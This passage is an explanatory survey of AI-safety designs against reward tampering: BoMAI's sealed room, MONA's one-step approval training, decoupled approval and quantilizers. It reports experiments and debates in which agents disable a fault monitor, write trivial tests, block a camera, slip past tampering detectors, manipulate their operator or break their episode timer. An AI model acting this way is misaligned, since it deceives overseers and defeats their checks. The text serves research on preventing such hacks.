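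Cohen and colleagues therefore bias the agent against such models from the start. They represent each world-model as a program with limited memory for use during episodes and unlimited memory for use between them. Each extra cell of limited memory multiplies the model's starting weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. Nothing leaves the room during an episode, so an accurate model can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. A model in which an episode's rewards depend on what that episode's actions cause outside must compute those effects during the episode, which should take more limited memory. With β = ½, a model that needs 20 more cells starts with about a millionth of the weight.

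The theorem assumes that every accurate model of this dangerous kind needs more of the limited memory than the true model does, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Under these assumptions, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models for good approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

There is little evidence for the memory assumption. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) compared the smallest neural networks that scored above the median on a public leaderboard for each of ten simulated control tasks. A task with 3 state variables needed a layer of 8 units, while one with 24 needed 1,600. Another task with 24 variables needed 400, so the number of variables isn't the only factor. None of these comparisons tested the assumption itself, which concerns adding an outside world to the same room.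 Cohen and colleagues present them only as a sign that researchers could test it.

Lowering β also raises the bound on the mentor's work, because the true model needs some limited memory too, and a harsher penalty reduces that model's starting weight w₂. The cautious imitator involved the same trade-off.

The theorems don't establish how many episodes any of this takes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible but unproven, since mentors could demonstrate it in the first few episodes. A practical version would also need shortcuts. One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* objected that BoMAI compares every possible sequence of actions in an episode, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the episode's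 length. Cohen replied that a faster search could replace this exhaustive comparison, but that researchers would have to check whether each shortcut kept the agent harmless.

### Where a drug project loses time

Suppose a company wants a molecule that blocks an enzyme and expects to need 20 rounds of design and testing. An unrestricted agent sends its designs straight to the laboratory's machines and reads the results as they arrive. With a boxed agent, each round takes three extra working days: one for the session, one to brief the chemists and one to prepare the results for the next session. If design time is otherwise negligible, the relative slowdown depends on how fast the laboratory works.

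| Laboratory time per round (invented figures) | Unrestricted agent, 20 rounds | Boxed agent, 20 rounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 200 days | 260 days | 1.3 |
| 1 day | 20 days | 80 days | 4 |
| 1 hour | 2.5 days | 62.5 days | 25 |

The box adds little to the total time when the chemistry is slow, but it causes nearly all the delay when an automated laboratory returns results within an hour. A three-day delay would be far too long for a trading agent that must respond within a second. Several boxed agents could work on different molecules at once, but this wouldn't shorten a series of rounds in which each depends on the last.

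The operator also limits how much information can get in and out. Someone who types 40 words a minute for eight hours enters about 19,000 words, far less than the data from a large screening experiment. In the published design, the glass box contains only the operator and some clothes, so the operator has to memorize the molecule unless the company can retrieve a record of the session afterwards. If the operator doesn't understand the molecule well enough to explain it to the chemists, nobody will make it.

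The operator must also give the reward before leaving, while the laboratory can test the molecule only afterwards. The reward therefore measures how promising the molecule looked. If the molecule fails, the agent can learn from the result in later episodes, but it keeps the reward for proposing it. The agent also has no reason to suggest an unpromising molecule whose test would be informative, because the benefit would come in a later episode. The operator can reward such suggestions, but must then do the project's long-term planning. Training on an overseer's approval relies on the same kind of foresight from the overseer, but does not require a sealed room.

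Cohen suggested a way around this for some tasks in his replies on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. An automated system could read the agent's text as a protein sequence, make the protein, measure what it does and give the reward. The reward would then reflect a real result, and no operator would slow the process. But the episode would have to last as long as the experiment, which lengthens the horizon of concern, and the box would have to contain whatever the agent designed.

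### Flattering the operator

A boxed agent can still tamper with its reward by manipulating the operator who provides it. BoMAI's design confines this manipulation to one room but doesn't remove the incentive for it. The agent gains by convincing the operator, and being correct helps only as far as the operator can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones.

In the forum discussion, the computer engineer Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the agent truthfully answers yes, the operator leaves and the remaining rewards are all 0, so the agent answers no. Dai suggested letting the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode, and Cohen agreed that this was possible. The agent would then have no reason to keep the operator in the room, though it would still have a reason to flatter the operator.

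Cohen's main response is that flattery is not an existential danger, so developers can experiment until the agent gives useful answers. The operators could, for example, return after a failed proposal and ask for the best argument against the next one. Cohen and colleagues also describe a version in which two agents argue opposite sides of a question and both lose if the door opens early.

Another variant replaces the reward with a score for how well the operator predicts events. The operator states the probability of an event, and the agent's score is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to the actual outcome. If the operator says 90%, the score is about −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't, so misleading the operator usually lowers the score. The agent's model treats the outcomes as independent of its actions, so the agent has no incentive to rig them.

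Dai objected to asking for counterarguments because the agent also chooses these to sound good. Each one would need its own counterargument, and the number of sessions could grow exponentially. Another commenter argued that the agent would never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator. Cohen expected manipulation to be quite hard compared with other tasks, and suggested adding a monitor who watches the operator and can set the rewards to 0. This would improve the answers but require a second person in every session.

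Dai also worried that the operator might leave with a persuasive but harmful set of ideas and spread them. Repeated experiments would give the agent more chances to find such ideas by accident. Cohen replied that the agent gains nothing from what happens after the episode, so it has no incentive to favour ideas that would cause a catastrophe. This makes a disaster less likely but doesn't ensure that the advice is good. Experimenting works well for a drug candidate that fails a laboratory test within days, but much less well for advice whose faults take decades to appear. Paul Christiano expected that people who relied on "answers that look good to a human" would fall behind rivals with less restricted AI advisers.

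Cohen and colleagues considered blackmail a more serious concern than flattery. The agent could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless it receives high rewards. But it can affect that world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

### Stopping the clock

The agent might also try to prevent the episode from ending. Cohen himself raised this problem on the Hear This Idea podcast. An agent that maximizes reward until a timer goes off can gain by breaking the timer. Designers should therefore base a safe horizon on how long it would take to break the timer, rather than how long it would take to conquer the world. Cohen thought people might still be fairly comfortable with a horizon of about an hour.

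If the agent can break the clock, episodes would have to be much shorter than the break-even horizon calculated earlier. In that example, tampering took 1,000 steps of preparation and was worthwhile only over horizons longer than 5,000 steps. But an agent that spends those 1,000 steps breaking the clock can then collect reward indefinitely. Any episode longer than 1,000 steps is therefore too long, however much reward the agent could earn honestly.

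BoMAI has some protection against this because its planning formula adds up exactly m rewards, however long the steps take. Each episode also has a time limit, but disabling it could only save steps that the limit would have cut off. To gain more, the agent would have to change the program that counts the steps. The computer is inside the concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. A simpler version, in which an external timer signals when the agent should stop counting rewards, would lose the protection of a fixed number of rewards.

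## Training one step at a time on an overseer's approval

A developer can also shorten an agent's horizon through the training formula alone, which lets the agent work outside a sealed room. At the shortest horizon, a single step, the agent has no reason to prepare for later tampering or for anything else, so its foresight has to come from another source.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), in which an overseer rates how useful each action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what the action leads to. Training adds this rating, called approval, to the action's immediate reward. The method draws on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for agents that take the actions their overseer would approve of.

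### Three ways to score an action

Suppose an agent in situation sₜ takes action a and immediately receives reward r(sₜ, a). Ordinary RL, one-step training and MONA score this action differently:

- Ordinary RL: r(sₜ, a) + E[γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …]
- One step only: r(sₜ, a)
- MONA: r(sₜ, a) + A(sₜ, a)

Here A(sₜ, a) is the overseer's approval. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a step could be a single click or a whole report.

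In an invented example, an agent has two steps to deal with a fault on a company's website. Its first step can be to install a quick patch, find the cause, or switch off the monitor that reports faults.

| First action (invented figures) | Reward now | Best reward at step 2 | Approval | Score in ordinary RL (γ = 1) | Score for one step only | Score in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install a quick patch | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
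| Find the cause | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Switch off the monitor | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The purely short-sighted agent installs the patch for its small immediate gain. Rewarding it for the overseer's approval as well leads it to look for the cause instead, even though the overseer underestimates the value of finding it. An agent trained with ordinary RL switches off the monitor, because a website with no reported faults earns the most reward at step 2. An agent trained with MONA leaves the monitor on as long as the overseer sees no use in switching it off, even if the overseer doesn't recognize that as cheating.

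Farquhar and colleagues use the broader term reward hacking for any way of getting high reward that the designers would not want if they understood it. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards, because neither affects the score of its current action. This removes the incentive for hacks that need several steps. The agent can still gain from a single action that looks better to the overseer than it is.

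### What approval can achieve in theory

Looking only one step ahead doesn't reduce the agent's performance if the overseer's approval always equals V*(s′), the most total reward that any policy could expect to earn from the next situation s′ onwards. An action's MONA score is then its immediate reward plus the most reward the agent could expect to earn afterwards, so the action with the highest score is the first move of an optimal plan. The same holds in every later situation, so the agent follows an optimal plan to the end.

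No overseer has such foresight, but Farquhar and colleagues also proved a result for an imperfect expert. Let V(s) be the total reward the expert would earn from situation s onwards, and let the approval for an action be V of the situation it leads to. If the agent copied the expert's action in s₀, the score would be exactly V(s₀). The agent picks the action with the highest score, so

V(s₀) ≤ r₀ + V(s₁).

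In the next situation, the same reasoning gives V(s₁) ≤ r₁ + V(s₂). Substituting this into the first line gives

V(s₀) ≤ r₀ + r₁ + V(s₂).

Repeating this to the end of the task leaves only the agent's own rewards on the right-hand side, so their sum is at least what the expert would have earned. If the task involves chance, the same steps work with expected values. A MONA agent can also do better than the expert, which a perfect imitator of the expert could not.

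How much better the agent does depends on the expert's view of the future, because the agent improves each action assuming that the expert takes over afterwards. A developer could make the improved agent the new expert, recalculate the approval and repeat. But this is policy iteration, a standard RL method that ends with the reward-maximizing policy, so it would bring back the incentive to tamper. Both proofs cover only measured reward, not true performance when the reward is wrong.

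Looking one step further ahead can reduce an agent's total reward, as an example from Farquhar and colleagues shows. The agent makes one real choice, between an upper and a lower path of three steps each. It earns a total of 91 if it looks one step ahead, but −91 if it looks two steps ahead. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one would produce these totals. The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and goes up, while the two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and goes down. Only an agent that looks all the way to the end is certain to find the best total. Similarly, a short-horizon agent could end up carrying out a long hack if the early steps happened to be well rewarded, although Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than an agent searching for one.

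### Tests, boxes and loans

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL on three tasks. For each task, they gave both methods the same rewards and changed only whether later rewards influenced earlier actions.

In the coding task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. A separate, unchanging copy of the model rates each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests cover. The program's score is the fraction of the tests it passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. Unlike MONA, ordinary RL gives the test-writing step credit for the program's later score, which rewards writing easy tests.

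The researchers trained ten agents with each method. After about 500 training steps, the agents trained with ordinary RL typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, the test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned it unchanged. Sorting it properly would have taken eight more characters and lowered the reward by 0.016. The MONA agent's program did sort the list. Ordinary RL reached a higher measured reward, but MONA did better on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld.

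This result is weaker evidence of how much an agent can learn from approval. Gemini already had extensive training on similar problems, so the researchers gave it room to improve by telling it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. Without this instruction, ordinary RL still learned to cheat, while MONA had nothing new to learn. The experiment therefore shows that MONA avoids damage that ordinary RL does, but it doesn't show that MONA can teach a model anything beyond its existing ability.

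The second task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should push in only one. It can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both. Ignoring the step penalty, cheating earns a measured reward of 2. The designers' scoring gives 1 for the first box and −1 for the second, so cheating scores 0 and pushing in only one box scores 1.

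The researchers calculated approval from a policy that does the task as intended. They then varied the horizon from 1 to 50 steps and added random noise to the approval, with standard deviations of up to 0.9:

- With exact approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.
- With noisier approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without cheating.
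- With no approval at all, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but MONA avoided cheating better than with very noisy approval.
- When agents had to move two or three boxes to block the camera, they could have a longer horizon before they started to cheat.

The last result fits the earlier calculation, in which longer preparation raised the break-even horizon. But outside a toy grid, designers won't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they will have to guess low and accept the lost performance.

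The researchers also trained neural networks on this task, running each method ten times. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from their released data. Ordinary RL cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time, while MONA cheated 0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also corrected a network that always cheated at the start, so its success doesn't depend on the agent never discovering the cheat.

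In the third task, Gemini summarizes a loan application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. It should ignore the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In five runs with each method, MONA reached roughly this score. Ordinary RL exceeded it by using nationality, even though a monitor penalized any mention of it.

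This loss would be real for a lender, because the MONA agent gets about 30% of decisions wrong, judged by the lender's own records. MONA is the better system only if the lender or a regulator cares how the system reaches decisions.

In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but settled on honest bidding, which MONA also produced, so the environment gave no useful comparison.

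### Approval that depends on results

An overseer could judge actions more accurately by waiting to see their results. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this on the loan task. An unchanging copy of Gemini read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. The agent still trained one step at a time and could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it learned to write summaries that led the copy to decide by nationality. Approval now depended on the outcome, which the agent could influence through whoever acted next.

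Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, from the safest to one that is identical to ordinary RL.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What it can reward |
|---|---|
| 1. Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Only steps in plans the overseer could carry out |
| 2. Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | Any step whose use the overseer can see |
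| 3. Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Also hacks that the predictor expects to pay off |
| 4. Finishes the task in a simulator or the real world and uses the resulting reward | Also hacks that the overseer might complete without noticing |
| 5. Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Most of what ordinary RL rewards, except hacks that rely on something the simulator lacks |
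| 6. Lets the agent finish the task in the real world | Everything ordinary RL rewards |

The main experiments used method 2, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice in many cases. Method 1 is probably too cautious, since people can often recognize a good plan that they couldn't have produced. Methods further down the table should generally raise measured reward and reduce safety, but nobody has measured either change in a realistic setting. Even using a prediction market to improve forecasts could be harmful. Traders who noticed hidden information about nationality in a loan summary would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why.

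### Move 37 and when to use MONA

AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who understood after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer who rated moves in advance would have given it low approval, and Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to learn with MONA.

Players could eventually trust Move 37 because Go rewards winning, which is exactly the goal. When the reward might be wrong, a baffling strategy that scores well could be a discovery or an unnoticed hack. In the website example, the third row of the table would contain the same numbers if the action were a legitimate repair that the overseer didn't understand, so MONA would reject that repair too.

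The capability lost by using MONA therefore depends on how much of a job's value comes from plans that nobody can recognize as good beforehand. Such plans probably account for a small part of the value of routine office work and a larger part of the value of research. An agent trained with MONA can still be superhuman in other ways. It could work much faster than people, or explain a new plan well enough for the overseer to see its merits.

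Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in 2025 not to use MONA on their current systems, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still notice most hacks and correct the reward. They recommended increasing monitoring first and using MONA once monitoring was no longer enough. They made an exception for any safety property so important that even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable.

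To show the danger of relying on monitoring, Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that is trained to make money and discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A basic scanner of outgoing code would catch this. But if developers use ordinary RL and penalize the agent for triggering the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA would not reinforce compression, because an overseer who had never thought about it would see no benefit in it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because both select for whatever survives.

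The advice depends on hacks remaining easy to notice. This is already less certain, since *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes models that reason about how they are evaluated and cheat in several deliberate steps.

### Ngo's objections and Shah's replies

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that training agents one step at a time makes them much harder to train and has no clear safety benefit. Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of *MONA*, defended the approach.

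Ngo's main objection was that one-step training would make capable agents harder to build. Suppose an agent sends an email and nobody knows yet whether it was good. In ordinary RL, the supervisor can give a reward of 0 and wait for the response, and a later reward will strengthen or weaken the decision to send the email. With one-step training, the supervisor has to judge the email immediately. Ngo thought that having to judge each of AlphaGo's moves in advance would have delayed the program by years or decades.

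Shah agreed that this is a significant handicap if people can specify rewards correctly. But he replied that for plans lasting a century, someone has to predict the results anyway, and the agent can't be trusted to do it. He also suggested that the overseer could watch a whole attempt before rating its individual actions. Ngo answered that this would restore the incentive for plans that manipulate the overseer over many steps. The loan experiment with outcome-based approval later supported Ngo's answer, and *MONA* advises against such approval.

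Ngo also showed that any one-step scoring rule M has an equivalent long-horizon reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. In the website example, finding the cause has a MONA score of 8 and leads to a situation where the best score is 10, so R is −2. A long-horizon agent would then expect −2 + 10 = 8, the same as before. For switching off the monitor, R is −20 and the expected total is 0, so this agent leaves the monitor on too. The overseer's low opinion of the action is what protects the monitor, and a long-horizon reward could in principle express the same opinion.

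Shah accepted the equivalence but argued that people make different mistakes with the two kinds of feedback. A simple reward, such as a point for every berry collected, can make seizing power the best plan, so a small error in specifying the reward can be catastrophic. He thought errors were less dangerous with approval, because an overseer who sees the agent trying to take over the world to get berries will disapprove. Ngo replied that a supervisor who notices this could just as well penalize it through the reward. He added that an overseer who wants a competitive agent must approve actions that gain resources, since resources help with most goals.

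They agreed that one-step training doesn't guarantee short-sighted thinking. An agent that predicts its overseer's approval well may do so by working out the long-term results of its actions, just as the overseer does.

Their disagreement about manipulation was harder to resolve. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favor of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and an accurate prediction would contain the propaganda. If the overseer's predictions are too vague to persuade the overseer, they may also be too vague for supervising detailed work, such as choosing the right bolts for a rocket months before its assembly. Shah hoped that AI assistance would make overseers more capable than the agents they train, so that they could judge actions by means other than forecasting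 the results.

The experiments in *MONA* count against Ngo's view that this method has no clear safety benefit. With identical rewards, one-step training removed cheating that ordinary RL had taught. But the experiments don't test his objection about lost capability, because people or simple programs could already judge every step in those tasks. Nobody has yet shown that approval can train an agent to do long projects whose steps are hard to judge.

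### Tampering within a single step

MONA doesn't protect approval from tampering, because even a one-step agent gains from tampering that works instantly, such as making the device that delivers approval show a high number. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by separating the action the agent takes from the action the overseer rates.

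At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first and asks the overseer to evaluate the second. Training uses that evaluation to adjust only the probability of the second action.

Suppose honest work deserves an approval of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0 but also adds 10 to the number the device shows. In ordinary approval training, working earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10, so the agent learns to press it. With decoupled approval, a question about work receives 1 or 11, and a question about the button receives 0 or 10, depending on which action the agent took. The extra 10 is equally likely whichever action the question is about, so the average approval for work is still 1 higher than for pressing the button.

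The proof generalizes this example. If tampering adds an amount c to the approval, and c doesn't depend on the question k, it adds c × ∂log p(k|s)/∂θ to the training adjustment. The agent chooses the question independently of the action that caused c, so the average of this product is the average of c times the average of the derivative. The average derivative is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. This tampering therefore doesn't change the average adjustment.

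Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, so an agent can change the feedback by moving a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
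| Ordinary RL with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| One-step approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| RL with secure access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning trains an agent to estimate the value of each action. One-step approval alone prevented most of the tampering. The remaining tampering was opportunistic. The agent gathered apples until it came across a block, threw the block, and went back to the apples. Decoupling reduced this further. With the policy-gradient method, tampering fell to 6%, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain from it. The detector did not help, because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

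The best decoupled agent earned about 7% less than the agent with secure rewards, a small loss of capability, though each result is an average of only two runs. The approval used to train the decoupled agent came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true reward, so the experiment measures how much capability is lost to decoupling when the overseer is already an expert. It leaves out what it would take to find such an overseer.

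The proof also assumes that tampering changes the approval of every action by the same amount. Breaking a meter might do this, but persuading a person usually changes the approval of some actions more than others. For example, an agent that convinces its overseer that an investment is safe raises the approval of that investment and lowers the approval of its alternatives, and decoupling can't remove the incentive to do this.

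### When a trained model gives the approval

Rating every step by hand would soon take too long. If a task has 100 steps and each rating takes a minute, rating 10,000 practice attempts would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years for one full-time overseer. Developers would probably train a model to predict the overseer's ratings instead, and the agent could then exploit the model's mistakes.

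Heath made a first attempt to test this in Camera Dropbox. He replaced the exact approval with the difference between two probabilities, each predicted by a simple classifier he had trained on examples. One was the probability that an action belonged to intended behavior, and the other was the probability that it belonged to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval.

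This gap is weak evidence of how much learned approval reduces capability, because that run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million, and most of Heath's settings had only one run each. The absence of cheating is equally weak evidence of safety, since an agent that seldom manages to push one box into the hole is unlikely to block the camera and push in two. Longer training might improve the agent's work or teach it to cheat the classifiers.

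## Quantilizers and other agents kept close to human behaviour

An agent can plan far ahead and still be unlikely to tamper with its reward if it chooses only among plans that a person might make. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such an agent in 2015 and called it a quantilizer. It has a base policy, usually an imitation learner, that gives every possible plan a probability. It also gives each plan a score, such as the plan's expected total reward. A q-quantilizer ranks the plans by score and picks at random from the best fraction q of them, weighted by the base policy's probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q shrinks towards 0 it becomes a maximizer that can use any plan to which the base policy gives a nonzero probability.

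MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market. A maximizer might cause a market crash because its score doesn't account for crashes. Few human trading plans cause crashes, so a quantilizer that picks from the best 1% of them probably won't cause one.

### The guarantee

Suppose the base policy picks plan a with probability p(a). The quantilizer discards every plan outside the best fraction q and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q, so that they again add up to 1. Its own probability for any plan, Q(a), is therefore at most p(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that plan a does, and c(a) is never negative, then

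Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ [p(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is thus at most 1/q times the base policy's. If people would seize control of their own reward in one plan out of a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10 million plans. The inequality holds for any c, so the designers don't have to list the possible harms. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing plans within this limit earns a higher expected score.

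The guarantee also addresses a flaw in an older design, an agent that stops at the first plan that is good enough. Such an agent might build a maximizer to do its task, since that plan is good enough too. A quantilizer will rarely build a maximizer if people rarely would.

### What a smaller q gains

If plan values are normally distributed, the best fraction q of plans averages φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean, where z is the cutoff for that fraction and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The second and third columns of this table show how the gain and the limit on harm change with q.

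| q | Average gain over the base policy, in standard deviations | Limit on expected harm, as a multiple of the base policy's | Guaranteed true performance if k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 | 1.65 |
| 0.026 | 2.32 | 38 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 | −6.63 |
| One in a million | 4.95 | 1,000,000 | −9,995 |

Lowering q from 0.01 to one in a million adds less than 2.3 standard deviations to the plans' average value and loosens the limit ten-thousandfold. If human plans save a company $1 million on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000, the 0.01-quantilizer's plans save about $1.53 million on average and the one-in-a-million quantilizer's about $1.99 million. An unrestricted maximizer might find a far more valuable plan that no person would think of, and the difference in value is the quantilizer's capability cost.

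The last column uses a result from *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), which treats true performance as the score plus a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and averages −k under the base policy, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. When k is a hundredth of a standard deviation, a q of about 0.026 gives the best guarantee. These guarantees assume the worst case, in which all the hidden harm falls on the highest-scoring plans. A developer needs an estimate of k to choose q, but nobody has a good estimate for rare catastrophes.

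In some jobs, perhaps including research projects and starting companies, a few plans are worth far more than the rest. Suppose the share of plans worth more than v is 1/v², for v of at least 1. The average plan is then worth 2, the average of the best 1% is 20, and the average of the best millionth is 2,000. Reducing q from 1% to one in a million multiplies the gain by about 100, whereas it less than doubled the gain with normal values. Choosing a larger q for safety therefore sacrifices more capability in the jobs where exceptional plans matter most.

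Heavy tails can also come from scoring errors. Suppose true values are normally distributed, but one plan in 10,000 is no better than average and scores 10 standard deviations too high because of an error. A 0.01-quantilizer picks such a plan 1% of the time, so it keeps nearly all of its gain over an average plan. A one-in-a-million quantilizer picks one every time and does no better than average. Making q smaller than the rate of serious scoring errors reduces both safety and performance.

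### When imitating or maximizing is better

Carey also worked out which way of choosing plans has the best guaranteed performance under different assumptions about the hidden part.

| What the score can leave out | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, but only limited benefit | A quantilizer |
| Limited harm, but unlimited benefit | Either maximizing the score or imitating people |
| Unlimited harm and unlimited benefit | Imitating people |

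In the second case, the harm a maximizer can do is limited, so it may as well take the plan with the highest score. If that limit is large, imitation is safer. In the third case, ordinary human actions may have huge good and bad effects that the score ignores and that roughly cancel out. A quantilizer that drops some of these actions might lose the benefits and keep the harms, so no q below 1 has any guarantee. MIRI also lists this as a situation where quantilizers do badly. An autonomous agent that runs a business or a laboratory may well be in this situation, while one that fills in tax forms probably isn't.

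Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. Each quantilizer was a network trained to imitate only the best-scoring fraction of human attempts. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the score measured how far to the right it was. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own points, but true performance subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it earns points indefinitely.

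Ordinary RL got high scores and low true performance on all three tasks. Its car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, its robot leaned forward and fell over, and its pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers had higher true performance than RL every time, but they were less successful against plain imitation:

- In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than the imitator, while quantilizers with a larger q were about as good as the imitator.
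- In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

The abstract's claim that quantilization outperformed the baselines therefore holds on all three tasks only for the RL baseline. The ranking of the tasks was also unexpected, since Video Pinball is the only task for which the theory gives quantilizers a guarantee.

One possible reason is a shortage of examples. The best 1% amounts to about 38 attempts in Hopper, but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. A company that imitates only its best employees' best work would face the same problem, because a smaller q leaves less to learn from. It could avoid this by training an imitator on everything, drawing 100 plans from it and keeping the one with the highest score. This raises no plan's probability more than a hundredfold, so the limit on harm is the same as for a 0.01-quantilizer. If the plans'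 values are normally distributed, the gain is about 2.5 standard deviations. This method takes more computation, because the company has to generate and score 100 plans for each one it uses.

### Many small choices

The limit on harm rises quickly with the number of steps if an agent quantilizes each step separately. Suppose a machine has 20 switches, and one setting of all 20 disables its safety system. A base policy that sets every switch at random produces this setting about once in a million tries. If the dangerous position of each switch scores slightly better than the other, an agent that uses q = 0.5 at every step chooses it every time. Each step doubles the limit, so 20 steps raise it by a factor of 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million.

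This is the worst case. If each step did separate harm and the harms added up, the total could only double. But the harm from tampering that takes preparation comes from how its steps combine, so the larger figure is the relevant one here. The problem is worse for language models because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Even with q = 0.99 for each token, the limit becomes about 23,000 times looser over 1,000 tokens.

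Quantilizing whole plans loosens the limit much less for the same gain. If the values of the 20 steps are independent and normal, the agent that uses q = 0.5 at every step gains about 3.6 standard deviations of the whole plan's value. An agent that ranks whole plans gets the same gain with q = 1/2,100, so it loosens the limit by a factor of 2,100 rather than a million. However, it must generate thousands of complete plans before it starts, and each plan must cover what to do if something unexpected happens. The problem also returns when the company runs the agent on one project after another, since the projects might do harm in combination. Ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI's summary.

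### An uncertain base policy

So far, the base policy has given each plan the probability that a person would choose it, but a real imitator has to estimate that probability. Cohen said on the Hear This Idea podcast that real situations are always at least slightly new, so a good imitator can't be sure what a person would do. It might give many strange plans a one-in-a-million chance each because it can't rule them out.

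Suppose one of these strange plans has a one-in-a-million probability under the base policy and gets the highest score by seizing control of the reward. A 0.01-quantilizer chooses it at most once in 10,000 times. A one-in-a-trillion quantilizer chooses it every time, because it picks only from the top-scoring trillionth of the base policy's probability, and this plan alone more than fills that. Cohen had expected a one-in-a-trillion quantilizer to be very useful and still unlikely to take over the world if its base policy matched people exactly. He said that with an uncertain base policy, "you're really just optimizing".

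This uncertainty limits how much capability a developer can safely get. Suppose the developer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a particular catastrophic plan. If people would choose that plan once in a trillion times and the base policy matches that rate, q can be as small as one in a billion, for a gain of about 6.2 standard deviations. If the imitator can only put the chance below one in a million, q can't be smaller than 0.001, and the gain falls to 3.4. The developer loses almost half of the gain because of the imitator's uncertainty, even though people are no more likely to choose the plan.

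### KL penalties

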